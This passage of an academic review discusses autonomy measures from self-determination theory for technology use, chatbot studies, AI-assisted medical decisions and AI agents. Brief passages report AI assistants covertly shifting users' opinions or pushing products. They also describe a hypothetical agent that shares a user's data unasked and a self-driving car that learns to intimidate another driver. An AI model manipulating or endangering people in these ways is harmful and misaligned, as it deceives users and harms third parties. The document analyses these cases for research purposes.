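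The researchers also gave people the System Usability Scale, to check the interface scale against an established measure. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with competence satisfaction at the interface and −0.73 with competence frustration, and more weakly with competence in the other spheres. This is good evidence that the interface scale measures competence at the right level. Autonomy had no comparable check. The nearest was a question about how much choice people felt they had over a behaviour, and its correlations with the need scores were only small to moderate.

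The sphere that best predicted overall satisfaction differed by product. For TikTok and Facebook, satisfaction of needs in the behaviour sphere (keeping up with friends and family) was the strongest predictor in the expected direction. For Blackboard and Moodle, only the interface predicted overall satisfaction. Frustration in life predicted lower satisfaction with TikTok but not with Facebook, where frustration with tasks did.

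These comparisons suggest that the spheres are not interchangeable, but they reveal little about autonomy because the researchers averaged its scores with those for competence and relatedness. For both social media apps, more frustration in the behaviour sphere also unexpectedly predicted higher satisfaction. The researchers suspect a statistical artefact caused by overlap between the scales, since the simple correlations were negative. If so, the other coefficients from the same analysis may also be unreliable.

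Autonomy frustration in life had a simple correlation of only −0.19 with a product's star rating, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. How often people used a product was barely related to their need scores. A company that tracks its ratings and usage could therefore easily miss the harm that concerned Calvo and his co-authors.

### Satisfied at the interface, frustrated in life

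The framework's case for several spheres depends on finding products that support autonomy at one level and undermine it at another. Burnell and colleagues looked for people who scored above the midpoint on both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life. These people made up 9% of TikTok users, 5% of Facebook users, 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users.

The authors call this "a sizeable minority", but it was roughly 27 people for TikTok and 9 for Moodle. The analysis was exploratory, and they report no test of whether the shares differ between products or exceed what careless answers would produce. Someone who scored just above 4 on both scales counts the same as someone who scored 7 on both. Given the group sizes, chance probably doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and Moodle, but it may explain the gap between TikTok and Facebook.

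The result supports the claim that some people have this conflict and that a survey of the interface alone would miss it. It gives less support to the researchers' initial idea that engaging products with easy interfaces can be the most addictive. Few students use Blackboard compulsively, yet the conflict was as common with Blackboard as with Facebook. A student whose course sets too much work might agree that Blackboard makes it harder to find time for what matters to her. The scale does not distinguish frustration with the software from frustration with the university that requires it.

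Burnell and colleagues do not report what share of the TikTok users with high frustration in life were happy with the interface. If 12% of users had high frustration, the 9% who were also happy with the interface would be three-quarters of them, and an interface survey would have missed most of the problem. If 40% had it, most would have disliked the interface too. They note that they surveyed only current users, so the sample excluded anyone who had deleted TikTok because it took up too much time.

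A tool can also frustrate people at the interface but benefit them in the behaviour and life spheres. *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, an interview study of people using digital health tools for chronic conditions, found only frustration at the interface, where people struggled with self-monitoring equipment. Many of the good experiences were in the behaviour and life spheres, because people became more aware of their health. A designer who evaluated only the interface would have underrated these tools.

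The timing of measurement also matters. Burnell and colleagues questioned people only once. Kerner and Goodyear found that need satisfaction fell among adolescents with fitness trackers. A single survey in the first week would have missed that fall, even if it covered the spheres well.

### Do the scales measure the right thing?

Huang, Desmet and Mugge (2025), in *Introducing the Fundamental User Needs (FUN) Scales*, object that the TENS scales confuse need satisfaction (how a person feels) with need support (what the surroundings provide). The sample items support this objection. For example, whether YouTube "provides me with different options" depends partly on YouTube, and a viewer can have many options without wanting any of them.

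This is a serious problem for a framework that separates willingness from control. The traveller who gladly lets a navigation app choose the route might give it a low score for options and customisation. The life items are closer to the definition because they concern what interests and matters to the person.

Newer scales don't solve this. The FUN scales cover 13 needs, including beauty, security and morality, and measure satisfaction and frustration with 39 items each. They give designers more detail, but they define autonomy partly as doing things your own way, and they have no separate versions for the interface, tasks and life. Moradbakhti and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, offer a much shorter scale of 12 items, which they tested with 821 people on a banking chatbot, a voice assistant, an exoskeleton and a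 care robot. It usefully separates feeling close to other people from feeling close to the technology. But it defines autonomy as feeling control over one's decisions and actions, and it doesn't measure frustration. A researcher who switches between these scales therefore also changes the definition of autonomy.

Some critics think that human-computer interaction researchers pay too little attention to such matters. *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research* (2024) examined 259 works on games and found that many applied SDT superficially and rarely questioned it. It attributed part of the problem to SDT researchers' own work on games, which engages little with the theory's details. The criticism is relevant here because Peters and colleagues adapted their interface and task scales from a questionnaire that Ryan and others developed for video games.

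### Chatbots and AI assistants

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure people's experience of chatbots. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025) reviews the published work on ChatGPT because what to measure, and how, "remains obscure". Some studies borrow scales of psychological needs from other fields. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot helped couples open up to each other, measured autonomy, competence and relatedness with three items each and then averaged all nine. If the chatbot had made partners feel closer but also pushed them to reveal more than they wanted, that average could have stayed the same.

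Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) applied TENS-Life to chatbots in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*. They had four language models advise seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the 28 conversations on the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on autonomy, with 5.29 for support and 1.05 for frustration, and Mistral-Medium did worst, with 3.76 and 2.10. Mistral-Medium also talked the most, producing more than three words for each word from the person seeking help.

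Simulation let the researchers study a crisis without putting anyone at risk, and they reported support and frustration separately before calculating a net score. But the simulated people had no needs for a chatbot to satisfy. The scores are one model's ratings of how supportively another model behaved, not a measure of how a caregiver would feel. TENS-Life is also an odd choice, because it concerns a technology's effect on someone's life as a whole, and a simulated person has no life outside the conversation. Fonseca and colleagues say their results on emotion would become meaningful only if studies with people confirmed them, and the same applies to these scores.

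### Deception that users do not notice

Even a perfect version of these scales would measure only whether people feel they endorse what they are doing, so it could not distinguish the informed viewer of the political videos from the uninformed one.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar limitation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked a book using either a search page or one of four versions of a chatbot. All four chatbot groups rated the experience more highly than the search group did, and most differences in satisfaction between the groups were not statistically significant, so these ratings would be a poor way to find out which chatbot was pushing a product.

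A researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the user's experience, starting with what the system does. This could come from company documents that state what the algorithm optimises, or from audits that use automated accounts, as audits of YouTube have done. The researcher should then ask users how they think the system works and compare their answers with the facts. If a viewer believes that the likes under a video reflect public opinion, the researcher can record this false belief, even though the viewer would never report feeling deceived.

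Researchers could help measure compulsive use by asking people, just before they open an app, what they intend to do, and comparing their answers with a log of what they did. This would identify the student who came for a lecture and stayed for something else, even if he enjoyed himself. But people also change their minds willingly, so researchers would need to ask him afterwards whether he was glad he had stayed.

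The questionnaires are more useful if people answer them again after learning the facts. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students respond to tutors they believe to be human or AI, participants rated how far each tutor supported their autonomy. The researchers told participants about the deception only at the end. Nobody withdrew their data, but that shows only that they were willing to stay in the study. Repeating the autonomy items then would have shown whether the students still felt the same about the tutoring.

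The same before-and-after comparison, using the TENS scales, would suit an experiment in which researchers tell only some viewers how YouTube picks their videos. If these viewers' autonomy scores held steady, the researchers would still have to check that they understood and believed the explanation before concluding that they endorsed what the software was doing.

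## How other researchers have used and disputed the framework

### What citing works take from the chapter

By 27 June 2026 the chapter by Calvo and colleagues had 123 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to Ewha Womans University's research portal. But authors can cite a chapter without using its method, and two philosophical works that cite this one took rather little from it.

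Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, quote the chapter's opening remark that digital technologies mediate most human experience. They also cite its spheres when arguing that researchers should consider effects ranging from the adoption of a technology to its influence on society. They do not adopt the chapter's definition of autonomy. They deliberately exclude people's sense of being autonomous, which can be mistaken, and so exclude research on how autonomous people feel when they use AI.

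Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cite the chapter in the introduction to *Autonomy by Design* as work on "our psychological need for feeling autonomous". This description fits the questionnaires, which record only what people feel, but it is too narrow for the whole chapter because it leaves out the condition about deception and the test of informed endorsement. Bennett and colleagues engaged more directly with the spheres and objected to how these divide up autonomy.

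The chapter also quotes a review that calls METUX "the most comprehensive framework for evaluating digital well-being to date". Burr and Floridi wrote the review with Mariarosaria Taddeo and submitted it to a journal in February 2019, so they were judging the 2018 model, not the chapter's account of autonomy and AI. Burr and Floridi also edited the collection in which the chapter appeared, so their praise is not entirely independent. It still carries some weight because the review covered 132 publications. But they were praising the model's breadth, and a literature review could not establish whether designers who used METUX made better products. The same review warned that systems for measuring wellbeing can overlook personal values and professional identity because they have no way to represent them. A company that relied only on METUX scores could make this mistake.

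### A doctor who follows an AI recommendation

Suppose a doctor sees nothing wrong on a scan, but the hospital's software recommends a biopsy. She has used the software for two years and trusts it, so she willingly orders the biopsy. By Calvo and colleagues' definition, she acts autonomously, provided she would still endorse relying on the software if she knew how well it worked. Her case seems less simple under other accounts of autonomy.

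Laitinen and Sahlgren think full autonomy requires the capacity to govern oneself, the exercise of that capacity, self-respect, and respect from others. It also depends on outside resources such as money and information. They call willingly deferring to someone instead of forming one's own judgement "cognitive heteronomy". The doctor feels no pressure, so she could be heteronomous in their sense but not in SDT's.

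Laitinen and Sahlgren say that AI systems should discourage this kind of deference, but they also accept the philosopher John Danaher's argument that delegating a task can itself be an autonomous act. Much then depends on how the doctor came to trust the software. Her reliance on it expresses her own judgement if she compared its record with hers and found that it catches cancers she misses, but not if she has simply stopped thinking about the scans. They would also want to know whether she is losing the ability to read scans herself.

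Laitinen and Sahlgren add an account of who is responsible. Software cannot literally respect anyone, because it is not a moral agent. But diagnostic software ought not to hinder people's autonomy, just as a clock ought to show the right time, even though neither has any duties. The duties belong to the engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators who can affect the software. To work out what the software ought to be like, they consider what a human in its place would owe the people affected. For example, a human colleague should not hide her doubts about a diagnosis, so the software should not present a doubtful result as certain.

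Calvo and his co-authors could reply that willing deference is not suspect in itself, since people defer to pharmacists and pilots. If the doctor trusts the software blindly and would stop if she learned its error rate, she already fails the test of informed endorsement. But this reply does not cover a doctor who learns the error rate, hears that her own skills are fading, and doesn't mind. She is autonomous by the chapter's definition, but Laitinen and Sahlgren would say that she is losing a capacity her autonomy requires. Their account of responsibility is easier to combine with the chapter, which calls designing for autonomy an ethical imperative but does not divide up the duties as they do.

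The two accounts also differ on recommender systems. Laitinen and Sahlgren find it implausible that recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, since a person can ignore an open recommendation. They object to hidden influence but also warn against treating users as helpless. By their standard, a nudge is acceptable if the people responsible could openly declare the influence when asked, and if users could know about it and accept it. This standard resembles informed endorsement but is more practical because a company can apply it before releasing a product. For example, YouTube's developers could ask whether they would be willing to show the reason for each recommendation next to the video.

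Another way to analyse the doctor's case is to separate authenticity from agency. Authenticity concerns whether the values and beliefs behind a person's action are their own. Agency concerns whether the person has real options and can carry out their decisions. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie draws a similar line between self-governance and self-determination.

Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may be labelled as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted. A doctor who happens to agree with NarxCare could have authenticity without agency, because she may act on her own medical values and feel no pressure, but she could not safely have disagreed.

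A doctor whose workplace penalises independent judgement may eventually stop wanting to disagree and come to think that independent judgement is overrated. The philosopher Jon Elster described such adaptive preferences using the fable of the fox that decides it does not want the grapes it cannot reach. The doctor's preference feels like her own, but she might not have formed it if she had been free to disagree.

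Calvo and colleagues have a fairly good reply about agency. Their working definition lists pressure separately from the feeling of being controlled, so it could cover a threat the doctor does not notice. An investigator who asked their questions about adoption would also look for the source of any pressure to use the software. But heteronomy in SDT covers only pressure a person feels, so Calvo and colleagues would have to decide whether unfelt pressure counts.

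Adaptive preferences are harder for them to handle, because the doctor could know everything about the software and still prefer to defer to it. John Christman's theory of autonomy suggests a remedy by requiring that a person also be able to accept her values in light of how she came to hold them. The chapter does not include this condition, but Calvo and colleagues could count the history of a preference among the facts an informed person should know. Someone would then tell the doctor that the hospital had penalised colleagues who disagreed with the software, and that she had stopped disagreeing soon afterwards. If learning this made her feel alienated from her preference, the preference would fail the test.

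### When the advice is wrong

Buijsman and colleagues worry about skilled decision-makers even when nobody penalises them for disagreeing. They study "domain-specific autonomy", the ability to govern one's own actions within a field of skill or expertise. It requires the competence to make good judgements in that field and authentically acquired values.

Buijsman and colleagues' main worry about competence is that AI systems give few signs of failure. A radiologist can see when a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan, and knows the image will be inaccurate. Diagnostic software may be just as unreliable on scans that differ from those it was trained on, but the doctor usually gets no warning. She cannot tell when to trust its recommendation, so she also cannot tell whether following it serves her aims. Long reliance can make this worse. Buijsman and colleagues cite research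 in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems.

They also argue that AI can change people's judgements and values without their noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. They still made more errors than an unassisted group after the researchers removed the system. In another experiment that year, Jakesch and colleagues had participants write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant biased towards one side. Participants tended to adopt the assistant's position in their writing and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it.

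Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts could accumulate over years of use. Vicente and Matute's experiments do not establish this, because they tested people on only one further task. The low rate of detection is a more immediate problem for the framework, because its questionnaires depend on what people notice.

SDT treats competence as a separate need from autonomy, so part of this dispute is about words. Calvo and his co-authors could describe what Buijsman and colleagues call a loss of autonomy as a loss of competence, since the doctor still acts willingly. They could also reply that she lacks informed endorsement, because she would not have followed the recommendation if she had known that the scan was outside the software's range.

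However, any doctor would reject a recommendation she knew was wrong, so the second reply implies that everyone who follows bad advice lacks autonomy, which would be an odd conclusion. A better test is whether she endorses relying on the software in general, given how often it fails and on what kinds of scan. She could then make an honest mistake without losing her autonomy, and designers would have specific information to disclose about the software's failures.

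Buijsman and colleagues' practical advice fits well with this reply. They suggest warning users when an input is unlike the training data, although they acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. They also recommend giving people work of their own instead of making them check the machine's. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tried this in breast cancer screening. One radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and patients were referred for more tests if either found a possible cancer. This was more efficient and detected cancer better than the usual practice of using two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising how to read scans.

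Buijsman and colleagues object to only some kinds of dependence on AI. They accept that a programmer who gets worse at writing code without AI may lose nothing important if the programmer and the AI produce better code together. Calvo and colleagues could agree, as long as the programmer endorses the arrangement.

### Design and governance

*Responsible AI: Two Frameworks for Ethical Design Practice* (2020), by Diana Robinson and three of the chapter's co-authors, Peters, Vold and Calvo, develops the chapter's approach for designers. It combines the spheres with a process for considering ethics throughout a design project, and uses both to analyse online therapy. Peters later wrote guidelines that turn research on psychological needs into advice for designers. Vold now has a project on AI and human flourishing, but it does not test the framework.

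In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) go through the stages of developing a machine learning system and give the people who build AI systems a diagnostic question for each effect on autonomy that they identify. They draw on Laitinen and Sahlgren for the idea that people need to develop the skills that autonomy requires. They also distinguish forced over-reliance, as when people must use a system to avoid social exclusion, from passive over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence or apathy.

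Their approach can reveal problems that a study of users' experience would miss. For example, developers may want to predict whether offenders will commit another crime, but the available data record only rearrests and reconvictions, which depend partly on where the police look for crime. Asking a judge whether the software's controls felt restrictive would not reveal this problem.

Subías-Beltrán and her co-authors use "heteronomy" differently from Calvo and colleagues. They use it for cases where a user loses autonomy because machine learning makes decisions on the user's behalf. They also associate full autonomy with total control over one's life, though they consider this unachievable and accept that people may choose to give some of it up. A team that combined their questions with the METUX scales would therefore first have to decide whether a contented user of a navigation app has lost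 any autonomy.

Subías-Beltrán and Irene Unceta expanded this approach in *Asking the right questions* (2025). Their framework has 39 questions and divides responsibility for the answers among managers, business teams, developers and designers, according to Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*. This addresses a practical weakness of the six spheres. Someone using the spheres might find that autoplay frustrates viewers, but would not learn who in the company should have prevented this.

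Questions alone may not change much if the company's income depends on the harmful feature. A developer may know that autoplay weakens viewers' control over their time but have a manager who wants viewing hours to rise. Assigning some of the questions to managers helps only if they are prepared to give up some revenue.

### Systems that converse

Researchers have recently applied self-determination theory (SDT) to chatbots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. SDT was already common in human-computer interaction research, so its use here does not show that the chapter influenced these works. These works still help identify where the framework needs to change.

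Researchers can study YouTube's buttons or autoplay setting separately from its videos, but much of a chatbot's interface is the conversation itself. Fonseca and colleagues, including Calvo, therefore had the model that rated their simulated conversations read both sides. They regard need support and need frustration as properties of the exchange, not of either participant alone. For example, a suggestion to call a clinic may help someone who has asked what to do, but feel controlling to someone who has already said they only want to talk.

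The wider activity can also change during a conversation. Someone may ask a chatbot for help with an email to an estranged brother and end up discussing whether to contact him at all. An investigator who classified the whole conversation as email writing would miss that discussion, which matters most. A better record would include what the person wanted at the start, how this changed, and whether the person or the chatbot introduced the change.

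*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used chatbots to reflect on their beliefs and on ethical dilemmas. They felt they were directing this exploration themselves, but according to the study, the AI also constrained the conditions under which they exercised their autonomy. They resemble the YouTube viewer who feels free while software selects the options he sees. A chatbot's influence may be harder to notice because it can shape which questions a person considers without presenting a list of options.

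*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that structured conversations helped people set more specific goals and make better plans. But people who used the more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals and had weaker intentions to act on them. The paper recommends protecting autonomy, for example by offering more flexibility and first helping people find goals that matter to them. Loss of autonomy is a plausible explanation for the weaker commitment, but a detailed plan may also have made people realise how much work the goal would take. Either way, a designer who judged the chatbots only by the quality of the plans would have missed that people were less committed to carrying them out.

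*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) proposes supporting autonomy by giving learners real choices between goals and letting them keep control of the conversation. This should help many students, but some may be happy to let an AI tutor choose the next exercise, just as a traveller lets a navigation app choose the route.

Companion chatbots require more attention to dependence in life as a whole. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they could no longer go for a walk without it. Attachment alone may make such users dependent, even if the software's controls and notifications don't pressure them. An investigator would have to find out whether they endorse this attachment or feel unable to do without the chatbot.

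### Systems that act for the user

AI agents create a different difficulty, because the user may not be present when the system acts. The interface and task scales measure what people experience while using a technology. If an agent books a trip overnight, its user doesn't experience comparing flights or accepting the airline's terms. She may be very satisfied in the morning without knowing that the agent ignored a cheaper train or agreed to share her data.

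Her endorsement therefore has to cover the authority she gives the agent beforehand, and she needs a chance to review what it did. Requiring her approval at every step would restore control, but it would also make the agent much less useful, and she may not want that control. It would be better to agree which decisions the agent may make alone and which it must bring back to her. For example, she might let it choose a seat but not share her medical details.

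*Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, makes a similar proposal. It recommends that AI decision support be clear enough for users to judge what the system is giving weight to, and that it respond when their goals change. Users should also be able to refuse its help, override it, and adjust how independently it acts. The system may help people think through the consequences of a choice, but it should not introduce its own goals. This last limit would be hard to enforce, because an agent that carries out a broad request has to set many smaller goals along the way.

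*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides autonomy into four kinds for older people who use AI agents: decision-making, goal-oriented, control and social responsibility autonomy. The last concerns the ethical and social effects of using an agent in a communal setting. For example, a care home resident might willingly let an agent listen for requests all day, but the agent would also hear people sitting nearby. The paper calls for ways to measure autonomy in such settings and for research that examines an agent's independence task by task.

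The care home example is a reason to consider the society sphere even when one agent serves one person. A thought experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) shows the problem more clearly. Two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, and the nervous passenger in front keeps braking. The car behind learns to drive very close to him, because he is then too afraid of a collision to brake. Its own passenger gets home sooner and may be delighted, without knowing how the car did it.
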